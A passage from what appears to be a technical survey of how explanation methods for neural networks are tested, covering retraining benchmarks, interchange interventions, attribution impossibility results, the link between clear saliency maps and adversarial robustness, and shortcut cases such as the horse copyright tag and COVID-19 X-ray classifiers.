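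The drawback is that the new networks are different models from the one being explained. ROAR measures where the information in the images is, and the original model may use only some of it. Suppose that occlusion correctly shows the marker model relying on the marker. The team removes the marker from every image and trains a new model, which learns to use the lungs and is still right 90 per cent of the time. Because accuracy hasn't fallen, ROAR scores a faithful map badly. Hooker and colleagues recognise that duplicated information can delay the fall and recommend removing increasing shares of the image. Accuracy would collapse once the lungs were removed too, but this would not show whether the original model used the marker or the lungs.

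A map can also score well because of its shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the pixels from each photograph in a set of bird images. Accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but 28 per cent when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, whereas a large rectangle can hide a bird's entire head. The rectangle would therefore seem a far better explanation, even though neither choice used any information about a model.

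This suggested that blurring a map, which makes its highlighted areas more compact, would raise its score. Blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on a revised version of the test. But it cannot add information about the model. If $A$ is the original map, $\tilde A$ the blurred one, $X$ the image and $Z$ the facts about the model and the method, then

$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\;\le\; I(Z;A\mid X),$$

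where $I$ measures how much the map reveals about those facts once the image is known. Song and colleagues also construct an extreme case with images of two pixels, in which the label depends only on the first pixel. A map that always points to the first pixel, whatever the model does, gets a perfect score and contains no information about the model.

### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid these ambiguities by testing methods on networks they built to work in a particular way. *InterpBench* (2024) contains 85 transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, each trained to carry out a known circuit. Software first converts a short program into a transformer. Further training then produces a more natural network in which changing an internal component has the same effect as changing the matching step of the program. One more network follows a simplified circuit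 for sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. Researchers can run a circuit-finding method on these networks and count the components it misses or wrongly includes.

Networks with planted circuits are an unusually favourable test for a method, so a failure is easier to interpret than a success. The networks are small (the one for sentences about names has six layers) and their circuits are tidy by design. A method might find every planted circuit and still struggle with one that formed during ordinary training and is entangled with thousands of others. The same doubt applies to experiments that plant shortcuts in a model and check whether explanations reveal them.

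Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They made the activations by adding together about 20 features at a time from a set of 3,200, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four types of autoencoder to recover the features, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The BatchTopK autoencoder recovered three of the 3,200, although it reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the activations. The two types differ only in that TopK limits the number of active features in each example, while BatchTopK limits the average over a batch.

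In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four autoencoders now reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so an autoencoder can miss them with little effect on its reconstruction score. This matters for robustness because a feature that is seldom active on familiar data may be the one that an unusual patient activates. An auditor who sees only the reconstruction score wouldn't know that the feature was missing.

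### Swapping values inside the network

Researchers can test whether a network follows a certain algorithm by changing one of the algorithm's intermediate results inside the network. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes if both checks succeed.

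Take the question of whether an item at \$5 costs between \$3 and \$8. Both checks succeed, and the answer is yes. Now take a second question, with the same item and bounds of \$6 and \$9, for which the lower check fails. The researchers run the network on both questions and find the activations that are supposed to hold the result of the lower check. They copy those activations from the second run into the first and let the network finish. If it really stores the lower check there, its answer to the first question should change to no. This is an interchange intervention. Repeating it on $N$ pairs of questions gives the interchange intervention accuracy,

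$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\tau(y_{\text{inv},i})=\tau(y_{\text{cf},i})\big],$$

where $y_{\text{inv},i}$ is the network's output after the swap, $y_{\text{cf},i}$ is the output that the algorithm predicts, $\tau$ converts either into a plain yes or no, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the network matches the algorithm on 90 of 100 pairs, for an accuracy of 0.90. This score may overstate how well the algorithm describes the network. If the swap should leave the answer unchanged in 60 of the pairs, copying activations that have no effect would score 0.60, provided that the network answered the original questions correctly. If the network matched on all 60, it changed its answer as predicted in only 30 of the other 40. The score therefore depends on the choice of pairs, and a reader needs to know how often the algorithm predicted a change.

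A network may spread an intermediate result over many units, so Huang and colleagues use a method called distributed alignment search to find it. The method learns a set of directions $Q$ in the space of activations and swaps only the part that lies along them:

$$r_{\text{inv}}=(I-Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}}+Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{src}}.$$

$r_{\text{base}}$ comes from the first question, $r_{\text{src}}$ comes from the second, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged. The search adjusts $Q$ until the swaps produce the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compared such methods on ordinary language models (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). Distributed alignment search did best at locating an algorithm's variables, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than a network's raw units. But a search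 trained to make an algorithm look right could succeed partly by fitting its training examples. Researchers can guard against this by scoring the result on new pairs and running the same search on a scrambled network.

Low accuracy is evidence against the claim that these activations hold this variable, though the network may hold it somewhere else. High accuracy is stronger evidence than a map provides, because the researchers predicted an effect and then produced it. But the evidence covers only the kinds of question they tried, and some swaps put the network in a state that no real question would cause. For example, if the price in the first question is \$10, it fails the upper check. Copying in a failed lower check then gives a price that is both too high and too low. Nobody can say how the network should behave in that state without assuming that it follows the algorithm.

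An accurate account of the marker model should also pass this test. To learn about a model's reliability, researchers have to use the account to predict how the model will behave on other inputs, as Huang and colleagues do when they predict which answers to unfamiliar questions will be correct.

### What some attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that feature attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than guessing on some common questions about a model. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference value, such as its output on a blank image. It is linear if, roughly, its scores for a sum of two models are the sum of its scores for each model.

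A model with one input illustrates the cause of the problem. Suppose a pneumonia score depends only on how cloudy the lung is, and is 0.10 for a clear lung and 0.80 for a certain patient. Completeness requires the attribution for cloudiness to equal the difference, 0.70. But at the patient's level of cloudiness, the score could be still rising, or it could have peaked at 0.95 and be falling. The attribution is the same in both cases, so if a doctor wants to know whether a slightly cloudier lung would raise the score, the attribution's likelihood ratio for that question is 1.

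The theorems extend this to models with many inputs, provided the models are flexible enough to bend in such ways near the input, as neural networks easily are. This is a worst-case result. It shows only that the attributions are useless for some networks, and the network a hospital has bought may not be one of them, though the hospital would need other evidence of that. The result also doesn't apply to plain gradients, which are not complete and do measure whether the score is rising. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. Here, the doctor could increase the cloudiness a little and see how the score changes.

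A different problem with circuits is that more than one may explain the same behaviour. In the two-part network described earlier, where A and B each copy the input, either one alone reproduces every output. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases systematically in networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Interchange interventions did not remove the ambiguity, because more than one algorithm could pass them.

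Different algorithms can give the same answers. To compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, a network could check whether at least one input is true and whether both are, and answer yes when only the first condition holds. It could also check for "only the first input" and "only the second input" and answer yes to either. Both algorithms give the same answers for all four possible inputs, so an analyst can use either description to predict them. The choice matters for a large model, where the analyst has tested the candidate circuits on a few thousand inputs and they may disagree on the next one. She should then report that she found several circuits and look for an input on which they differ.

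### Disagreement and agreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measures how much different methods' explanations of the same prediction disagree. The measures are based on interviews with data scientists about what disagreement meant to them. One is the share of top-ranked features that two methods have in common, and another counts a shared feature only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction under both methods. Popular methods often disagreed by these measures, and practitioners tended to resolve the conflict with ad hoc rules of thumb.

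Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are accurate by their own definitions. Suppose a model reports pneumonia if it detects either a marker or a cloudy lung, and an image has both. Covering either one alone doesn't change the model's output, so occlusion gives each a score of 0. SHAP also measures the effect of covering each one when the other is missing, so it gives each half the credit. A doctor who sees only the occlusion scores might conclude that the model uses neither.

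Schuster and Boge offer the criteria described earlier as a way to proceed without known answers. If two methods with the same goal give explanations $X(z)$ and $\hat X(z)$ of a prediction $z$, agreement between them means that

$$d\big(X(z),\phi(\hat X(z))\big)<\varepsilon,$$

where $\phi$ converts one method's output into the form of the other's, $d$ measures the difference between them, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference one is willing to tolerate. Each method must also explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Schuster and Boge point out that a method fails this check if, as Adebayo and colleagues found, it draws much the same map for a trained network and a scrambled one. They also cite a case in which adding a constant to every input altered several kinds of saliency map, although the network's predictions stayed the same.

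These conditions work better together than separately. Random static differs between models, as it should, but it also differs between nearly identical images, so it fails. An edge detector treats similar images alike but gives the same outline for every model, so it fails too. Some incorrect methods still pass. For example, an excellent method with its ranking reversed, so that the least important pixels come first, still gives similar maps for similar cases and different maps for different ones. Two reversed methods also agree with each other as well as the originals did. Consistency checks can't detect this error, but removing the highlighted pixels would reveal it. Schuster and Boge suggest using benchmarks with known explanations to measure how often consistent explanations are correct.

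Agreement may also come from a shared bias. Integrated gradients and the simpler method of multiplying a gradient by the input both include the pixel values in their results. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient in such a product with random numbers and found that the image still dominated the result. So the two methods could agree on a bird because both maps contain a picture of the bird. An auditor can estimate how much of the agreement comes from this bias by applying both methods to a scrambled copy of the network. If they agree almost as well there, their agreement is little evidence of what the network learned. If the agreement largely disappears, this bias doesn't explain it, though the methods may share others.

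### Three standards for claims

Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020) that researchers relied too much on intuition. They cited saliency maps and single-neuron studies as work in which researchers produced appealing pictures without stating what observation would prove the interpretation wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) share this concern in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* and set three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a test could show it to be wrong, reproducible if it holds up across repeated runs and changes in the data, and predictive if it forecasts what the model will do in new conditions.

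They judge four families of methods as follows.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts named by experts, such as a narrowed joint in a knee X-ray, and then bases its answer on them. Claims about the model are easy to test because an expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves, but the concepts seldom carry over to another task. Sparse autoencoders do badly on reproducibility because their features depend on the text used to train them. Lee and colleagues cite a feature linked to refusing requests that appeared when researchers trained the autoencoder on chat conversations but did not carry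 over to ordinary web text.

The table records a position paper's judgments, not measurements, and it rates methods although the standards apply to claims. Researchers can base a falsifiable claim on a saliency map, for example that covering the marker will lower the pneumonia score below 0.5 in at least nine out of ten clinic images. They can also use an interchange intervention to support a claim too vague for any result to contradict. Probes rate highest on reproducibility, but the probes applied to BERT's representations of film reviews also worked on scrambled copies of the model, so a finding can be reproducible without reflecting anything the network learned.

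Lee and colleagues see causal methods as an improvement on heat maps, but find three common faults in the features these methods identify. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, the same change works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and several different features may seem to control one behaviour. Their example is a network that translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires choosing between masculine and feminine. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, and a certain neuron is active whenever the network chooses the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest a bias, or it might detect males, which would be harmless. Both interpretations are falsifiable, but repeating the experiment on similar sentences would not rule out either one. To choose between them, researchers need a sentence about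 a female doctor or a male nurse, for which the two predict different results.

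## Clear saliency maps and adversarial robustness

A saliency map made from the plain gradient usually looks like noise for an ordinary image classifier, but often looks like the object in the picture for a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. If clear gradients and robustness are correlated, an auditor might hope to recognise a robust model by its saliency maps.

An early sign of the connection came from Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained small networks to recognise digits and letters, and minimised

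$$H(y,\hat y)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x H(y,\hat y)\rVert^2,$$

where $H$ is the usual training loss, which compares the predictions $\hat y$ with the true labels $y$. The added term penalises a network for reacting strongly to small changes in the pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The gradients became easier to read, and the networks resisted adversarial images made to fool other networks. They still seemed vulnerable to attackers who had access to the network itself.

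Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the most harmful small change to each training image and teaches the network to classify the altered image correctly. They plotted the loss gradients for images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and a subset of ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice, while the standard networks' gradients looked noisy. They suggested that people ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network that learns to ignore them will rely on features closer to the ones people use. They compared the pictures by eye and called these experiments "only exploratory". Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of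 Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing, so it is not limited to adversarial training. Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's behaviour over noisy copies of an image and can also provide certified robustness.

A model with a messy gradient may be more accurate than one with a clear gradient. Tsipras and colleagues describe an artificial task with one strong cue, which is right 95 per cent of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 900 weak cues, each a number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. A classifier that averages them is right more than 99 per cent of the time, but an attacker who shifts every weak cue by 0.2 can make it almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack. Its gradient is concentrated on that cue,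 while the averaging classifier's gradient is spread over all 900 weak cues. Both gradients correctly show which cues the classifiers use, but a hospital that expected no attackers would do better with the averaging classifier, even though its gradient is harder to read.

### The link in a linear classifier

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, derived the connection for a classifier with the score

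$$f(x)=w\cdot x+b.$$

Here $x$ lists the pixel values, $w$ gives each pixel a weight, and $b$ is a constant called the bias. The classifier predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The gradient of the score with respect to $x$ is $w$ for every image.

An attacker who adds a change $e$ to the image alters the score by $w\cdot e$. For a change of a given length, the effect is greatest along the direction of $w$, where a step of length $t$ alters the score by $t\lVert w\rVert$. To reach the decision boundary, the attacker has to bring the score to zero, so the shortest distance is

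$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Etmann and colleagues measure the resemblance between the image and the gradient by their alignment,

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\lVert w\rVert}=\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If $b=0$, the alignment and the distance are equal, so a gradient that looks more like the image means that an attacker has to make a larger change.

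An example image has two pixels, $x=(4,3)$. Classifier A has weights $w=(3,4)$, so $w\cdot x=24$ and $\lVert w\rVert=5$. Classifier B has weights $w=(4,-3)$, so $w\cdot x=7$ and $\lVert w\rVert$ is again 5. The table shows each classifier with and without a bias.

| Classifier | Bias | Score | Alignment | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 24 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
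| A | −20 | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 13 | 20 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

A has a clearer gradient than B with or without the biases. Without them, A is also harder to fool, but with them, an attacker can change A's answer with a fifth of the effort needed for B.

The way a team stores its images can introduce a bias. Suppose the team subtracts an average image, $(4,2)$, from every input and changes A's bias from 0 to 20 to compensate. The image becomes $(0,1)$, and A's alignment falls from 4.8 to 0.8. The distance is still 4.8, because the classifier gives every image the same score as before. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that alignment depends on such choices. The distance also does not depend on the true label, so a model with a large $\rho$ may make a wrong prediction that is hard to change.

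### What changes in a deep network

A deep classifier computes one score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. In most such networks, each logit is linear within a small region around an image, but the weights and the bias differ from region to region. Etmann and colleagues therefore compare the winning logit with its closest rival. If $g$ is the gradient of the difference between these two logits and $\beta$ is the part of the difference that comes from biases, the approximate distance to the boundary satisfies

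$$\tilde\rho(x)\;\le\;\frac{|x\cdot g|}{\lVert g\rVert}+\frac{|\beta|}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

Alignment and robustness nearly agree when the bias term is small. If it is large, the gradient can closely resemble the image while a small change to the image still flips the answer, as with A when its bias is −20. A saliency map usually adds another error because it shows only the gradient of the winning logit, which may point in a different direction from $g$.

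Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a larger network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, varying the strength of a gradient penalty like the one Ross and Doshi-Velez used. They then attacked each model with three methods, using 1,000 images. On ImageNet, models with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment between images and their saliency maps. On MNIST, alignment rose with robustness at first and then levelled off.

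The results for individual images were less encouraging. On MNIST, an image's alignment was closely related to its distance from the decision boundary, but on ImageNet the two had no visible correlation. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder task, which requires a much less linear network. On ImageNet, the average clarity of a model's maps helped to rank models by robustness, but the clarity of one map did not indicate how easily an attacker could change the model's answer for that image. A doctor who trusts one diagnosis more because its map is unusually sharp is relying on the same inference that failed on ImageNet.

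### Realistic and unrealistic changes

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation that doesn't require a network to be almost linear. Very few of the possible arrangements of pixels look like photographs, and those that do lie roughly on a thin surface, or manifold. A small change to a photograph can keep it on the manifold, as when a dog's head turns slightly, or move it off, as when static is added.

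The gradient can be split in the same way, into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it. Srinivas and colleagues prove that for very small random noise $u$,

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}}f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}
=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]},$$

where "off" marks the part that leaves the manifold. Suppose the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 away from it. Then 16/25, or 64 per cent, of the model's sensitivity to noise is to unrealistic changes. If training reduces the 4 to 1, that share falls to 10 per cent, and the gradient now mostly describes a realistic change to the image, so a person can recognise something in it.

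Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it isn't obvious why sensitivity to unrealistic changes should shrink most. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier needs some sensitivity to realistic changes, those along the data manifold, to tell a cat from a dog, but can lose sensitivity to unrealistic ones without losing accuracy. They say they have no rigorous proof of this.

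Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support the account. They estimated the manifold around each image with a separate network and trained ResNet-18 classifiers with increasing amounts of robustness. To score the clarity of the gradients, they measured their resemblance to gradients from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. As they increased the penalties, the classifiers first became less sensitive to unrealistic changes, while their sensitivity to realistic ones hardly moved, and the gradients became clearer. With still larger penalties, sensitivity to realistic changes fell too. Accuracy then dropped steeply and the gradients became less clear again. Excessive training also reduced clarity and accuracy on a version of ImageNet with small images. Two models on opposite sides of the peak could therefore have equally clear gradients and very different degrees of robustness. (Srinivas and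 colleagues measured how far outputs moved under noise, and did not report accuracy under attack.)

They also argue that the best possible classifier's gradient covers only the "signal", the part of the image that carries information about the label. In one test, they placed a letter A above or below each MNIST digit as a distraction. Both the standard and robust networks were less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much greater for the robust network.

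Srinivas and colleagues' definition requires a distraction to be statistically independent of the label. The clinic's marker in the X-rays is not independent of pneumonia, so it counts as signal. If the team adversarially trained the marker model, it would probably have a clear gradient in the shape of the marker. The model might well resist small changes to the pixels too, but it would still fail at the third hospital. Seeing the marker in the gradient would be far more useful to the team than knowing that the gradient is clear.

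### Training for clear gradients

Most of these experiments start with robust training and observe clear gradients. An auditor needs to infer robustness from clear gradients, and researchers have sometimes made that inference. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) presents less noisy saliency maps as an additional test of robustness. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses saliency maps during training to imitate adversarial training, and reports that finer maps bring larger gains in robustness.

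Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction more directly. They trained networks to have clear gradients without showing them any adversarial images. Their objective was

$$H(y,\hat y)+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g_c(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $f_c$ is the logit for class $c$ and $g_c(x)$ is a target for its gradient. The added term depends only on the gradient's direction, so it does not reward short gradients as Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty does.

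Nobody knows the ideal targets, so Ganz and colleagues tried several. A simple target points from the current image towards the average image of class $c$. A more sophisticated one comes from a diffusion model, which can estimate how to make an image more realistic in general and how to make it more realistic as a horse, for example. Subtracting the general direction from the horse direction leaves a direction that makes the image look more like a horse.

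The table gives the percentage of images that the networks classified correctly before and after AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The $L_2$ attack limits the overall size of the change to 0.5. The $L_\infty$ attack limits the change in each pixel to 8/255 of its range on CIFAR and 4/255 on STL, a small dataset of larger photographs. ViT is a vision transformer, a different design from ResNet-18.

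| Data and network | Training | No attack | $L_2$ attack | $L_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Clear gradients (diffusion) | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| | Adversarial ($L_2$) | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | Standard | 80.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| | Clear gradients (class average) | 79.0 | 13.7 | 0.2 |
| | Clear gradients (diffusion) | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
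| | Adversarial ($L_2$) | 72.8 | 43.0 | 8.1 |
| STL, ResNet-18 | Standard | 82.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Clear gradients (diffusion) | 74.8 | 66.0 | 43.5 |
| | Adversarial ($L_2$) | 55.0 | 46.0 | 23.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Standard | 74.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Clear gradients (diffusion) | 55.9 | 29.3 | 8.2 |
| | Adversarial ($L_2$) | 58.1 | 30.5 | 8.0 |

These gains are large for networks that never trained on an altered image. As $\lambda$ increased, the gradients became clearer and the networks more robust. Adding the gradient term to TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, raised accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack from 43.5 to 45.8 per cent.

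But the word "imply" in the title is too strong. The ViT trained on class averages had clearer gradients than the standard one, yet it classified only 0.2 per cent of images correctly under the $L_\infty$ attack. Ganz and colleagues also knew of no accepted measure of clarity, so they changed images to raise the probability of a class and checked by eye for features of that class. Most importantly, they showed only that one way of producing clear gradients also produces robustness. An auditor who finds clear gradients in a supplier's model doesn't know what produced them, and other ways of producing them may not improve robustness.

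The experiments described here date from 2017 to 2023, and most used small networks and small images. They don't establish how strong the link is in today's much larger vision models. The differences between ResNet-18 and ViT are a reason to measure the link again for each new design.

### Different gradients for the same answers

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, describe a way to change a network's gradients without changing its answers at all. Choose any differentiable function $g$ of the image and add it to every logit, so that $\tilde f_i(x)=f_i(x)+g(x)$. Then

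$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

$$\nabla\tilde f_i(x)=\nabla f_i(x)+\nabla g(x).$$

The factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels in the first line, so every probability stays the same, but the second line shows that the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$. For example, if the marker model's logits for an image are 2 for pneumonia and 0 for healthy, the probability of pneumonia is 88 per cent. Adding $g(x)=5$ changes the logits to 7 and 5 but leaves the probability at 88 per cent. If $g$ is instead a large multiple of the total brightness of the lung area, the gradient of the pneumonia logit will highlight the lungs, although the model still relies on the marker and gives the same answer for every image. Because the original and altered models are equally robust, the difference between their maps can't be evidence about robustness.

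This affects any saliency method that uses the gradient of a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret's examples include the original gradient maps of 2013 and SmoothGrad. It also affects tests that delete pixels and record the change in a logit, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead. Adding $g$ does not change the gradient of the loss, which Tsipras and colleagues plotted, or the gradient of the difference between two logits. But Srinivas and colleagues used logit gradients in their 2023 experiments, and Ganz and colleagues used them in their training objective. A network could match any part of the target that all classes share by adding a suitable $g$, without changing its answers.

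Nobody adds such a function in ordinary training, so the structure in ordinary networks' logit gradients must have another source. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. When they trained a network on CIFAR-100 to improve this model, its gradients became more structured, but its accuracy fell from 78 to 72 per cent. They conjecture that adversarial training has a similar effect. If they are right, a clear gradient may reflect what the network has learned about how dogs look more than how it tells dogs from cats.

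Using loss gradients removes this problem, but Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two models can have nearly the same loss and very different loss gradients. For example, a function that never exceeds 0.001 can have an arbitrarily steep slope if it oscillates fast enough. Adding such a function to the score of classifier A, without a bias, could make the gradient very noisy while moving the decision boundary by about 0.0002. A noisy gradient therefore doesn't prove that a model is brittle.

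### Gradients as a check on attacks

An auditor who can compute a model's gradients can also attack it, because many attacks use those same gradients. A thorough attack directly tests robustness to small changes, so the clarity of the saliency maps adds little evidence beyond it.

Gradients can still help show whether an attack was a fair test. Ross and Doshi-Velez examined distillation, a supposed defence in which a network trains a second time on the probabilities from its first training. On MNIST and notMNIST, the distilled networks' gradients were usually so close to zero that the computer rounded them to zero. A simple gradient attack then left the images unchanged, so the networks appeared robust. They no longer did when Ross and Doshi-Velez used adversarial images made with another network's gradients.

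Tsipras and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about their adversarially trained networks. Following those networks' gradients gradually turned a picture into a recognisable example of another class, so an attacker could evidently use the gradients. The networks were therefore less likely to have withstood smaller attacks only because their gradients were uninformative.

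## Finding shortcuts with explanations

Explanations have been most useful for pointing developers to possible faults. When a saliency map highlights the wrong part of an image, developers can suspect a fault and test for it with an experiment that doesn't depend on the map. If the experiment confirms the fault, the map's faithfulness no longer matters much.

Researchers often call reliance on a shortcut "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see the face. Painting the marker out of an X-ray tests a model in the same way.

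### A source tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the small patterns in an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. The deep network did better on most objects, but the two were almost level on horses. Average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks the horse pictures above the others, was 81.60 per cent for the deep network and 80.45 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

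Lapuschkin and colleagues explained both classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a classifier's score back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but some of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted a line of copyright text in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such text, and the people who assembled the benchmark had not noticed it.

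Two edits confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer detected a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

They concluded that this classifier would probably fail to detect horses in real-world photographs, though they inferred this from edited pictures rather than measuring a fall in accuracy. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so erasing every tag from the benchmark would make the classifier newly miss at most about a fifth of the horses. But many of the untagged pictures came from horse shows, and the classifier had also learned to look for hurdles. A picture of a horse grazing in a field would contain neither a tag nor a hurdle.

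Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also had a computer group all the horse maps by similarity. It found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide ones. Using the same technique, they found a shortcut in the deep network too. The network accepts only square images, so its developers had padded non-square ones at the borders, and on aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the padding to recognise aeroplanes, and its output changed considerably when the researchers padded the images differently. They had already inspected maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand without noticing the shortcut.

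### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, taking positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). Their first dataset combined 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, even in the style of lettering, would therefore predict the disease.

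They tested the models on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, and also trained models on the Spanish images and tested them on the first dataset. On new images from the dataset they had trained on, the models had an average area under the ROC curve above 0.99. On the other dataset, DeGrave and colleagues measured 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. (The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, announced that accuracy had fallen by half, which is a different and more alarming claim.)

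In this case the researchers ran the outside test first, and the explanations then helped them find the cause of the performance gap. Simpler models generalised no better. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted arrows, the diaphragm, the corners of the image, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

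The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative images look positive and vice versa. The network altered the cloudiness of the lungs, but it often changed the letters and the image borders too. DeGrave said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that the altered images typically fooled the classifiers. The classifiers must therefore have used something that the network changed, but this test could not show which change mattered.

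To test the letters separately, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost 50 per cent. The odds for the positive image fell by a factor of nearly 280, but its probability was still about 99 per cent. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as the letters did, and only about four raised the negative image's score as much. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images. This raised the odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold, but the probability stayed below 1 per cent. Both cues influenced the model, but on these images only the letters came close to reversing a prediction.

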